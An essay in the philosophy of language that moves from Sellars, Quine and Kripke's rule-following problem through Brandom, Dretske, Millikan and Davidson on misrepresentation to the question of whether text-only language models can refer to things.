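Sellars's account changes what the permutation argument shows. Under Quine's shift, "rabbit" applies to everything in the universe except a given rabbit, but every speaker goes on making the same moves as before, so the German "Kaninchen" is still a •rabbit•. Quine considers the shifted interpretation a rival that no evidence can exclude, while Sellars doesn't consider it a rival at all, because it only rearranges the terms of a relation he doesn't believe in.

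Sellars's view that a word's meaning is its job raises a new difficulty, because chess pieces also have jobs but aren't about anything. Something else has to explain why German speakers are talking about rabbits rather than playing an elaborate game.

### The robot's picture

Sellars's explanation is what he called picturing. He introduced it in *Being and Being Known* (1960) with a humanlike robot of the future. *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* (Sachs 2021) quotes the passages at length. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation, and the reflections carry information about the layout of its surroundings and its own body. It wanders about, recording its "observations" on a tape and adding to them by deductive and inductive "inferences". It guides its "conduct" by applying wired-in "resolutions" to the situation it "finds itself" in. Over time, it becomes better adjusted to its environment.

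Suppose the robot has scanned three sides of a shed and adds the fourth to its tape because every shed it has been round had four. It now steers as if there were a wall at the back, and if it finds the back open, it alters the tape. Certain marks on the tape correspond to certain walls, and their arrangement corresponds to the arrangement of the walls. The tape pictures the shed in that sense, although it looks nothing like one. A gramophone record pictures a song in the same sense. Sachs notes that Wittgenstein used this example in the *Tractatus*, from which Sellars took the idea of picturing.

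Correspondence alone establishes very little, because with enough ingenuity someone could devise a rule pairing the marks on any sufficiently long tape with the parts of any shed. Sellars therefore insisted that one cannot separate the picture from the mechanical and electronic processes that the tape is involved in. The correspondence that matters is the one by which walls produce marks on the tape, which then steer the robot around them.

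Sachs connects this with cybernetics, the study of self-governing machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener named. Sellars owned Wiener's 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a machine compares the movement it made with the one it was supposed to make and uses the difference to correct itself. On Sachs's reading, feedback distinguishes Sellars's pictures from Wittgenstein's. He adds that the record is a slightly misleading example because it preserves nearly all the structure of the music. An animal's senses are probably more like a compressed sound file, which discards much of that structure.

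Picturing is thus a real relation between physical things, and for Sellars it fills part of the role that a causal theory of reference fills for other philosophers. It also has some of the same problems as causal theories, because a mark that corresponds to a rabbit normally corresponds to a rabbit stage as well.

Sellars accepts as a plain matter of engineering that the robot has a picture of its world. He is more cautious about the rest, putting "observations" and "inferences" in quotation marks and saying that we would describe the robot as coming to know more and more facts if we permitted ourselves to speak of it in human terms. According to Sachs, Sellars distinguishes two ways in which a mind can correspond to the world. Picturing belongs to "the real order", where the tape and the shed are both physical objects. Signifying, which we attribute to a word when we say what it means, belongs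 to "the logical order". Sellars thought that philosophers in the tradition of Plato and Aristotle had confused the two, and so came to believe that the intellect knows things by taking in their immaterial forms.

Sellars, then, denies that picturing a shed amounts to signifying one. It is harder to say whether the robot's marks might also signify. On his 1974 analysis, that depends on how far a mark on the tape functions as "shed" does in our language, and the robot does make entry, inference and exit moves of a kind. It can't talk about its own marks or criticise them, as a full member of a linguistic community can. But Sellars allowed that a child's utterances can function in the way that gives them meaning before she can do this, while her parents think about that functioning on her behalf. The robot's engineers could claim to do the same for it. Sellars's quotation marks show his caution,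 but they aren't an argument against that claim.

Sachs proposes that picturing is what a single self-correcting system does, and that signifying is the coordination of several such systems with one another. A robot alone in a yard would then picture the shed but signify nothing. Two robots might begin to signify if they corrected their marks against each other's as well as against the shed. This proposal goes beyond the 1960 paper, but it explains why Sellars could describe the picture by looking at one machine, whereas his account of meaning always involves a language that several people share.

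Sellars can also use picturing to answer the objection about chess. In an essay from about 1950, which Sachs discusses, he argued that some events in the brain must belong both to an animal's habitual responses to its surroundings and to the web of inference. Without such events, our symbols would make no difference to what we perceive or do. A chess player's moves don't help her find her way to the door, whereas someone who says "The door is on the left" has added to a map that she uses to get around. The word "and" doesn't picture anything, but it helps her put the map together.

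Richard Rorty was a committed follower of Sellars for twenty years but began to distance himself in 1979, as Sachs (2018) recounts in *We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader*. He objected that Sellars's account of picturing brought back the idea of language as a mirror of the world, which he thought Sellars had taught everyone to do without.

### What Jones believes about the youngest spy

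In 1968, Quine and Sellars argued over a more technical matter that bears on when a person is thinking about a particular thing. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" differs from "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy." The first sentence may become false if we replace "Ortcutt" with another description of the same man, since Ralph may not know that the description fits him. The second is about the man, however we describe him. In "Some Problems about Belief", Sellars tried to define the second kind of belief in terms of the first. He adapted Gottlob Frege's idea that inside a report of belief, a name stands for a concept of the person instead of the person. Sellars hoped that terms for the same concept would then be interchangeable.

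In *Replies*, Quine (1968) pointed out that, under the definition, if Ortcutt exists and Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, then Ralph believes this *of* Ortcutt. Quine had once accepted that inference, but Robert Sleigh had since found a difficulty with it. Suppose Jones believes that there are spies but suspects nobody in particular. He also believes that no two people were born at exactly the same moment, so he believes that the youngest spy is a spy. The inference then implies that he believes this of the youngest spy, and therefore that there is someone whom Jones believes to be a spy, which is false. Quine credits Saul Kripke with the remedy, which is to stop accepting the inference.

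The words "the youngest spy" pick out one person, assuming Jones is right about spies and their birthdays. Jones understands the words, but he isn't thinking about that person in the way a detective thinks about a suspect. Understanding a description that fits exactly one thing is not always enough for someone to think about that thing in the detective's way.

Quine's other objection was that replacing people by concepts doesn't make the terms interchangeable. Let *a* and *b* be the concepts of Ann and of Bob, and let F*a* and F*b* be the claims that Ann and Bob are spies. Jones believes F*a*, which is false, and he doesn't believe F*b*. Now let *d* be short for this description:

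*the concept that is a if* F*a is false, and b if* F*a is true*

Since F*a* is false, *d* is *a*. But Jones thinks F*a* is true, so if he reasons correctly he will take *d* to be *b*, and he doesn't believe F*b*. So he believes F*a* and doesn't believe F*d*, although "*a*" and "*d*" stand for the same concept. This can happen because a concept, like a person, can be described in roundabout ways that a believer may get wrong. Quine advises anyone who wants to speak of beliefs about particular things to give special status to descriptions that depend on traits by which the believer knows the thing. He regarded this as a form of essentialism, the doctrine that some ways of specifying an object are privileged, and he disliked it.

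Quine preferred not to admit such concepts at all, because he had doubts about when two expressions have the same meaning. Sellars responded in "Reply to Quine" (1973), and he reprinted substantial parts of that and two other papers in *Meaning as Functional Classification*. There he treats "that" in a report of belief as a kind of quotation. To report that the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 occurred to Jones is to report that Jones said, or was about to say, a •2 + 2 = 4•. The report mentions a person and a kind of utterance, and needs no concept as a third object. On this view, we should also expect that "*d*" can't replace "*a*", since the two expressions have different functions. Treating belief as quotation doesn't by itself show what the detective has that Jones lacks.

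Quine had already raised a doubt that applies to this reply. Answering another critic in *Replies*, he asked how far we may depart from a man's words and still attribute the resulting statement to him, and he found no clear rule. Sellars could accept that. The jobs of words are more or less alike, and how alike they must be depends on why we are reporting what the man said. But Quine's thesis about translation is stronger than the claim that there is no clear rule. If he is right that two good translators can disagree about whole sentences, two people with the same purpose could classify the same foreign sentence differently, and its use would not show that either had made a mistake. Sellars needs the moves within a language to rule this out. He gives reasons to think they constrain translation, but I can't find an argument that they allow only one translation.

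### Propensities, sets and neutrinos

By their 1978 symposium, Sellars and Quine agreed on much. Both thought that children learn to speak from other people in public circumstances, and that they pick up the different parts of a language together. Sellars said nobody learns a language in layers, like a cake. Neither believed in meanings as objects that words are attached to. Both accepted talk of the mind as a theory about what lies behind behaviour. Quine had written in *Replies* that beliefs should have the status of hypothetical states of the nervous system, and that he was "as behavioristic as anyone in his right mind could be". Verhaegh finds the same moderation in the Kant Lectures of 1980, where Quine opposed "excessively restrictive" forms of behaviourism.

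One of Quine's two objections in their later exchange is that verbal propensities are vague. Quine relied on dispositions too, but an experimenter could test for his by asking a question. Sellars's propensity to say something has no such trigger, and it may never show itself if the person isn't in the mood to think aloud. Suppose a man waits silently at a bus stop, thinking that the bus is late. It is unclear whether he was about to say "The bus is late" or "It should be here by now." Sellars can answer that either would do, since they have nearly the same job. It is harder to say what makes it true that the man was about to say anything. Sellars can appeal to some state of the brain that a later science will describe, but Quine explained dispositions that way too, so the objection is about how much a theory may rely on such a state before anyone can identify it.

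The other objection concerns abstract objects, and on this point Quine and Sellars really disagreed. Quine compared sets with neutrinos. Nobody can see either, but in his view we are entitled to believe in both because our best theory of the world includes them. He had explained in *Replies* how people come to accept things they cannot see. They first learn "there is" for bodies they can see and touch. They then extend it to bodies that are out of sight only because they are somewhere else, and later to bodies too small for our senses. Eventually, system and analogy matter more than visibility in deciding what there is. Quine did not mean to belittle such things by calling them posits, since they are real from the standpoint of the theory.

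Sellars replied that theory explains our causal contact with neutrinos but not with sets. A neutrino occasionally strikes a nucleus in a tank, the collision produces a flash, an instrument records it, and a physicist reports a neutrino. The theory that posits neutrinos also describes this causal chain. In Sellars's terms, physicists can make language-entry moves with "neutrino", and the particle can have a place on the map they steer by, whereas the role of "set" consists entirely of moves between words.

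For Quine, referring to sets means using variables that range over them, which requires no causal contact with sets. The physics that explains the tank and the flash uses mathematics that seems to require sets. If Sellars wants to keep the physics and deny that "set" stands for anything, he has to carry out his programme of turning talk about abstract objects into talk about words. That is much harder for mathematics than for "triangularity". There are more real numbers than there could ever be inscriptions, so most of them will never have a word of their own. Quine saw the appeal of such a programme and tried in 1947, with Nelson Goodman, to describe the language of mathematics using only actual marks, but he later decided that science could not do without abstract objects. Sellars could appeal to the rules for forming inscriptions instead of the inscriptions themselves, but he would then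 have to explain talk about rules without treating rules as abstract objects.

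## Whether dispositions can yield a standard of correctness

Sellars explained a word's meaning by the moves people correctly make with it, so he needed an account of what makes a move correct. Suppose a girl has learned to say "dog" when she sees a dog, but also says it when she sees a fox in poor light. She seems to be making a mistake, but if her word meant *dog or fox* rather than *dog*, she would be right.

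A disposition is a fact about what something would do in given circumstances, such as a glass breaking if dropped. The girl is disposed to say "dog" when she sees a dog, and also when she sees a fox in dim light. If she means by the word whatever she is disposed to apply it to, she means *dog or dimly lit fox*, and what she says of the fox is true. By the same reasoning, no one could ever misapply a word. But someone who means something by a word must be able to misapply it. A theory that explains meaning by dispositions therefore has to distinguish the dispositions that set the standard of correct use from those that lead to mistakes.

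A dispositional theory of meaning could count only what a speaker says in good conditions, such as daylight, when she never calls a fox a dog. But daylight is useless for telling stars from planets, so no single list of good conditions will work for every word. If good conditions for "dog" are defined as those in which she applies the word correctly, the theory assumes the meaning it is meant to explain.

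The theory could instead count the remarks she takes back as mistakes. When the fox turns and shows its tail, she says "Oh, it's a fox." This is an improvement, because she rejects her first remark herself. But people also withdraw true remarks when a confident friend contradicts them, so the theory still has to separate corrections from new mistakes.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the difficulty its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument and the main replies. Imagine a woman who has done many additions, all with numbers below 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

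- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

All her past answers fit both plus and quus. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past meaning is 5. The sceptic asks which fact about her made it true that she meant plus, and she may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. He doesn't accuse her of forgetting anything or of adding badly. If no fact made it true in the past that she meant plus, none makes it true now.

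Sellars could dismiss Quine's reinterpretations of "rabbit" because speakers make the same moves under all of them. He can't dismiss the reading of "plus" as quaddition in that way, because "68 + 57 = 125" is false on that reading and speakers would have to make a different move.

The woman might say that she learned a rule: count out 68 marbles, then 57 more, then count the whole pile. The sceptic will reply that "count" might also have meant something that agrees with counting only for small piles. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any further instruction she cites.

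She does better to say that she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. That excludes quus as defined above. But the view that meaning plus consists in such a disposition faces three problems:

- *Finitude.* Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. She isn't disposed to give their sum, so her dispositions also fit a function that agrees with addition for all manageable numbers and gives 5 for the rest.
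- *Error.* A man who regularly forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions settle meaning, he means a function of his own, for which 28 is right.
- *Normativity.* Her disposition tells us what she would answer, whereas what she means is supposed to tell us what she should answer.

In reply to the problem of finitude, Simon Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions also cover endlessly many cases. For example, a glass is disposed to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being any different from how it is now, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently long numbers. With a brain like that, she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody infers from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

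Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that someone means addition if, in normal conditions, she is stably disposed to give the sum. Conditions are normal when she is clear-headed, and her disposition is stable if the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as she answers more questions. According to the encyclopedia, a critic can object that a woman who meant some variant of quus might have the same disposition and be constantly wrong. The critic can add that "normal" could exclude her only by a clause about what she means. Warren could reply that such a woman is impossible, because on his theory having the disposition just is meaning addition. The man who forgets to carry is a harder case, because he may be clear-headed and his disposition to leave out the carry may be stable.

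The theory can count him as mistaken only if it covers more than his answers to sums. If he lays out 19 apples and another 19 and counts 38, he will probably cross out his 28. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections succeed only against theories that tie each meaning to a single disposition, and that all of a speaker's dispositions together may determine what she means. This view explains the man's error and the girl's remark about the fox. But when dispositions conflict, some must count for more than others, and it is unclear what in the speaker could determine which.

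David Lewis would look for the standard of correctness outside the speaker. He thought more natural things were more eligible for words to refer to, and that adding was more eligible than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian can see no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also point out that people know what they mean without comparing how natural the candidates are. Lewis can answer that people need not know something by knowing what makes it true, but he must then explain why they are such good authorities on what they mean.

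The problem of normativity may be less serious than it looks. Nearly everyone agrees that a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses, but it is controversial whether speakers are also obliged to use it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical "should": if the woman intends to keep to what she meant, she should say 125. A dispositional theory could accept this if it could identify the correct answer, but the problems of finitude and error cast doubt on whether it can.

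### What trainers know and learners don't

Sellars had worked on a related difficulty almost thirty years before Kripke's book. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he asked how anyone could learn a first language if she had to understand its rules to obey them.

Sellars thought that speaking a language takes more than conforming to its rules, which only means doing what they require, no matter how one came to do so. Someone who happens to move pieces of wood in accordance with the rules of chess isn't playing chess, since a player makes her moves because of the game.

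Pattern-governed behaviour falls between following rules one has in mind and conforming to them by accident. An example is the child whose parents trained her to say "orange". Sellars compared such behaviour with that of a honeybee returning from a clover field, which turns and wiggles in a dance that directs other bees to the flowers. The bee does not have the dance in mind, but each wiggle occurs because of its place in the dance, since bees whose nervous systems produced the whole pattern survived better than others. Learning can produce the same result within one lifetime, through reward instead of natural selection.

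In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about what ought to be the case. Akagi's example of the second kind is "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour". A clock cannot obey this rule, but a clock that strikes at ten past is wrong, and its keeper ought to correct it. Parents reason similarly that children ought to say "red" in front of red things, so parents ought to praise them when they do. The rule about what children ought to say is not an instruction to the child. She conforms to it because her parents obey the rule about what they ought to do.

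Sellars thought that even adults do not decide to perceive or infer. One can decide to look in the next room, but one cannot decide to take there to be a burglar in it. He contrasts two men who both go from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". The first just passes from one sentence to the other. The second reasons that he is entitled to the first sentence, that this entitles him to the second, and that he may therefore state it. Only the first man is inferring the second sentence from the first, since the other is deciding what he may say. If every inference needed such a decision, reaching that decision would need a further inference, and the regress would return.

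Pattern-governed behaviour is common, and most of it means nothing. In *Language, Rules and Behavior*, Sellars discusses a dog that sits up when its trainer snaps his fingers, and denies that it acts on a rule. But the dog's behaviour is pattern-governed by his later definition, because the trainer had a rule in mind when he rewarded it. If the dog lies down instead, it gets the exercise wrong. The definition excludes a falling stone, as Akagi notes, because nothing selected the rate at which stones fall, but it includes the clock, the dog and the parrot. The child differs from them because her responses belong to a system that includes inference and action, and because she will one day criticise other people's remarks and her own.

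This explains how someone can be subject to a rule that she doesn't know, but not what makes it that rule rather than another. Parents check only finitely many of their daughter's sums, and all of them also fit some variant of quus. They intend her to add, but the sceptic will ask what makes it true that they mean addition. Appealing to natural selection doesn't help, because it too has worked on finitely many cases. Gauker (2025) makes a broader complaint, that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are.

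### Keeping score

Brandom bases the standard of correctness on what speakers hold one another to. He calls conversation "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means concerning what people must or may do. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* he explains that a speech act's significance lies in how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge for themselves.

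Suppose the girl tells her brother, "There's a dog by the shed." He takes her to be committed to the claims that there is an animal by the shed and that it is not a fox. Because she has good eyesight and has just come from there, he also takes her to be entitled to what she said, and he may repeat it on her authority. Then he goes out and sees the fox. He still takes her to be committed to what she said, but no longer entitled to it, and he expects her to withdraw it. She has made a mistake because she committed herself to more than she noticed. In Brandom's words, making a claim is "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". Whether a language model could have such a commitment depends partly on whether it, too, can be responsible for what it has said.

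Brandom holds that standards of correctness come from how people treat one another. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he imagines a community whose members must display a certain kind of leaf before entering a hut. If someone enters without one, the others treat his behaviour as incorrect by barring him from the weekly festival.

Barring people from festivals seems to be just another disposition, and *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) argues that no amount of behaviour or disposition could specify a determinate norm. Everyone the villagers have barred so far lacked the leaf, which fits both a norm of always showing a leaf and a norm of showing a leaf until next spring and a feather afterwards. The norm also can't be whatever the villagers are disposed to punish, because then they could never bar someone by mistake.

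Brandom replies that he never meant to describe their attitudes as bare dispositions. People can be correct or incorrect in barring someone, and in criticising those who bar him. Brandom will not use words such as "means" or "refers" to describe the practice that gives words their meaning, but he does use words such as "correct" and "entitled". No one is the final judge. The brother distinguishes what his sister thinks she has said from what she has really committed herself to, and someone else can apply the same distinction to him or to the whole village.

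This answers the objection by giving up on explaining how a standard could arise from what creatures do. We learn only that it arises from what they do correctly. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, defends a reading of Brandom that avoids both reducing norms to something else and arguing in a circle, though it requires correcting Brandom's own description of his project. Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is a normative notion and argues that, contrary to Brandom, it cannot be analogous to obligation.

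The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection that even if some noises are correct and others incorrect, the pattern may still fit several interpretations. This objection is weaker against a norm that covered every sum, which would exclude quus because plus and quus give different answers to some sums. Such a norm would not exclude Quine's shifted interpretations, but a follower of Sellars can dismiss those.

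Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain correctness without appealing to the community. A child who has heard "2, 4, 6, 8, 10" says "12" and takes this to be the appropriate way to go on, although she has no rule in mind. For Ginsborg this sense of appropriateness is primitive, and the correct uses of a word are those the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. On this account, a lone speaker has a point of view on her own responses, which the clock lacks. But if the man who forgets to carry regards 28 as appropriate, Ginsborg needs some other reason to call him wrong.

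### Learned indicators

Other philosophers look for a standard in the history of a creature's responses, whether or not the creature can give reasons. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* would rule this out, because it proposes that something can determine the correctness criteria for a sentence only if it can motivate a speaker to use the sentence as she does. A frog's ancestry doesn't motivate the frog to respond as it does. But the requirement concerns sentences, and the American philosopher Fred Dretske was looking for a simpler kind of correctness, like that of a fuel gauge.

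Smoke indicates fire only when there is a fire, so it can't indicate one falsely. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its makers and users gave it the job of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give an animal's internal state such a job without anyone assigning it.

Suppose a bird eats an orange butterfly and is sick. Seeing the orange wings produced some state in its brain, and the bird learns to turn away whenever that state occurs. The state came to control the bird's behaviour because it indicated a nasty butterfly, so its function is now to indicate nasty butterflies. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings later triggers the state, the bird misrepresents that butterfly as nasty.

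This resembles Sellars's account, except that it needs no trainer with a rule in mind. It also helps with the case of the girl. In an earlier version, from 1981, Dretske held that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when it occurs only in the presence of the right things. Jerry Fodor objected that if someone had shown the girl a dimly lit fox during that period, she would have said "dog" then too, so her state had indicated a dog or a dimly lit fox all along.

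The later version has a better answer. Her parents would not have praised her for calling a fox a dog, so the presence of dogs explains why her response succeeded. But the explanation now depends on what her parents would have praised, and they might themselves mistake some foxes for dogs. The bird's case is better, because its stomach doesn't respond to how butterflies look. But the stomach's response doesn't determine whether the state represents a nasty butterfly, a poisonous one or just something orange that makes birds sick.

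### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan, whom Sellars taught, applied the idea of a job to products of natural selection. A frog snaps at passing flies because cells in its eye respond to small dark moving things, so it may also snap at lead shot that an experimenter rolls past it. The frog has made a mistake if the signal from its eye represents a fly, but not if the signal represents a small dark moving thing, even though the frog gets no food.

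Natural selection does not appear to settle whether a frog's target is flies or small dark moving things. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things left more offspring because those things were usually flies. Fodor argued that the frogs can be described as selected for catching either, since the two went together in the ponds where frogs evolved.

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan answered that we should look at the systems that use the signal instead of those that produce it. The signal triggers a snap, and the catch goes to the frog's stomach. This helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the catch was food, and its darkness and movement did not nourish them. Snapping at lead shot is therefore a mistake, even if most of the frog's snaps are mistakes. Similarly, a rabbit may bolt at a hundred harmless rustles for each real fox, but rabbits have the alarm only because it helped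 their ancestors escape real foxes.

Karen Neander disagreed with Millikan because selection also shaped the frog's eye to detect small dark moving things, and an eye that responds to lead shot is working as a healthy frog's eye should. She therefore took the signal to represent small dark moving things. Even if Millikan is right that the signal's content depends on what feeds the frog, the signal might mean *fly*, *food* or *something nourishing and not poisonous*, and nothing a frog does seems to distinguish these. But a signal caused by lead shot is wrong on all three readings. The frog can therefore misrepresent something even if no single English word best describes what it represents.

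Millikan also answered Kripke in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning at an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye, rather than by flying towards her. One can invent another rule that agrees with this one for every angle at which a hoverfly has ever turned and differs for the rest. Millikan argued that only the first rule explains why males caught females, because it describes the geometry of interception. Like Lewis, she prefers one candidate to another that fits the same cases, but she prefers it because it explains the hoverfly's success.

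It is much harder to find a history of success that requires addition for numbers nobody could ever write down. Millikan can appeal to the functions that people acquire by learning, but that learning again depends on the parents, who can supply only finitely many sums. Her theory also implies that an exact copy of a frog, assembled by chance, could snap at lead shot without misrepresenting anything, because it has no history. This approach, called teleosemantics, depends on a history of selection or training, so philosophers have been able to apply it to language models.

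### Two creatures and one cause

Donald Davidson, who was close to Quine, started from a problem about causes. When a child says "dog", the dog is one cause of her remark, but so are the light that reaches her eye and the activity in her optic nerve. Nothing about the child alone seems to determine which of these she is responding to. Suppose her mother also responds to the dog, and notices how the child responds. Different light reaches the mother's eye, but lines drawn from each response back through its causes meet at the dog. Davidson called this triangulation.

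A second creature also makes it possible to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. When the fox appears and only the child says "dog", their usual agreement breaks down. Two animals can also respond to the same thing and to each other, but Davidson did not think this was enough for thought. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be false. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought such understanding required communication in language.

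Davidson needed the shared cause to settle what "dog" means, but it does not. The lines from mother and child meet at the dog, and also at a stage of the dog and at an animal that is either a dog or a fox. If both of them call foxes seen in dim light "dog", their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Claudine Verheggen, who has developed Davidson's argument, accepts that it cannot derive meaning from anything simpler. She takes it to show that nobody could have standards of correctness without having talked with someone else about things in a shared world.

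Davidson, however, required that people communicate but not that they share a language, so the mother and child need not use words alike. Gauker thinks this was a mistake that kept Davidson from addressing what basic linguistic communication is. In Brandom's account, the brother can hold his sister to the consequences of "dog" because the word belongs to a language they share.

### Norms as engineering

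Quine thought that norms for enquiry needed no special source. In a 1986 reply to Morton White, he called the normative part of the theory of knowledge "a branch of engineering". On this view, once we state a goal, "ought" describes what works to achieve it. An engineer who says that a bridge ought to have thicker cables means that it will fall down without them. Someone who wants to predict what she will observe ought not to consult fortune-tellers, because their predictions fail.

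This fits Kripke's hypothetical "should" well. If the woman wants to go on as she meant to, saying 125 is the way to do it. It also fits the girl, who wants her brother to know what is by the shed but has chosen a word that will mislead him.

But a goal has content too. The girl can aim to tell her brother what is there only if she can already think about things being there, and the woman can aim to keep to her past meaning only if she meant something. Engineering can explain how to reach a goal, but not what makes it that goal. Creatures can pursue survival without thinking, but survival is the wrong standard for truth, because the nervous rabbit's false alarms are part of a policy that helps it survive.

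Quine can still call the girl wrong. The other people looking at the fox will deny that it is a dog, and their verdict counts because "That's a dog" is an observation sentence. If they all took the fox for a dog, he would say they were all wrong, based on what zoologists know about foxes. He would be speaking from within his own theory of the world, as the brother judges his sister from his own point of view.

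### What it takes to misrepresent

The accounts disagree most clearly about a creature that responds to the wrong thing and never finds out. Suppose trainers have rewarded a parrot for squawking "That's red" at red things, and it now squawks this at a white cup under a red lamp.

| Account | What a system needs in order to misrepresent | The parrot and the white cup |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dispositions | A disposition that is reliable in normal conditions | Mistaken, if red light is abnormal |
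| Sellars | A place in a system of perception, inference and action | Incorrect by the trainer's rule, but the parrot has said nothing false |
| Brandom | The ability to undertake commitments and hold others to theirs | No claim, so no false claim |
| Dretske | An inner state that learning has put to work because of what it indicated | Mistaken, if the rewards depended on red things and not on red light |
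| Millikan | A signal whose past usefulness depended on how things were | Mistaken, on the same condition |
| Davidson | Communication with others and the idea that a belief can be false | No belief, so no mistake |
| Quine | A goal by which to judge the response | Mistaken, if the goal is to report red things |

On Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, the parrot can be wrong even though it will never notice. They can treat the girl's "Oh, it's a fox" as a further achievement, in which she corrects a representation that already had content. Brandom and Davidson think she would have had nothing to correct if she could not take part in such exchanges. Dretske's and Millikan's less demanding accounts leave it uncertain exactly what the frog or the parrot represents. Brandom and Davidson can say more precisely what the girl got wrong, but only because they start with people who already tell correct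 remarks from incorrect ones.

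## Whether a system trained only on text can refer

The parrot, the frog and the girl who took a fox for a dog all respond to things around them. A text-only model never encounters a dog, a fox or anything else that its sentences seem to be about, because all it receives is what people have written. One well-known argument concludes that its words can't be about anything, however well they fit together:

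1. *Only form.* All that a text-only model receives is form, meaning symbols that differ in shape and come in a certain order.
2. *Form is not enough.* The shapes and order of symbols do not settle what the symbols are about.
3. *Access.* A system's words can be about things only if something within the system's reach settles what they are about.
4. So a text-only model's words are about nothing, except insofar as its readers interpret them.

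The second premise is the most secure. Quine's permutation argument shows that knowing which sentences are true would not settle what their words refer to, and the order of symbols on a page gives a model less information than that. Most critics deny the third premise, which owes much of its appeal to three thought experiments.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in notes in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and passes back the ones the book prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his replies for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program, which only manipulates symbols by their shapes, can't be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man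 is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera. Searle answered that the camera's signals would only be more shapes for the man to look up.

Even if Searle is right, the words on the man's slips might still refer to things. The tourist with a phrasebook doesn't understand his Hungarian sentence either, but its words refer to the station.

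In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what connects symbols with things, and called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes his example of a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every word it looks up leads only to more Chinese words. Codebreakers sometimes decipher an unknown language from texts alone, but Harnad pointed out that they already know another language and a good deal about the world.

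Harnad's remedy was to have a system discriminate between things by features that its senses detect, and attach its most basic symbols to the resulting categories. If it could already pick out horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links a symbol to another representation inside the system, and doesn't explain what connects that representation to horses. The objection goes slightly too far, since horses do cause a horse detector to respond. But the detector may also respond to a cow at dusk, so Harnad still needs to explain which of its responses are correct.

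The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus that knows no English taps the undersea cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways. Bender and Koller thought its small talk might be convincing, but predicted that it would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved.

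Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions. The octopus was never very similar to these models, because it had overheard only two people, whereas their training text includes instructions for building catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Many readers will still feel that its messages lack meaning, but if it passes every test the castaways can set, that feeling is the only support the example provides for the third premise.

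Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation. They may be right, but a word can refer even if the person using it has never learned what it refers to.

### Words with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, support this with an example. At a picnic, ants wander through the sand and leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, a text message with those words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

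Yet Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article, and that sentence was false. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history links it to Peano. Luke took the name from the article, whose use of it goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. They add Hilary Putnam's example about deferring to experts, in which a man who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech.

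On this externalist view, the third premise is false. A word's history can determine what it refers to even if the speaker doesn't know that history and couldn't discover it. The symbols in a model's training text have histories too. If developers trained a model on the article that Luke read, and it produced the same false sentence, its "Peano" might be linked to Peano in the same way as Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it would be. They argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, not on whether it has had the right experiences.

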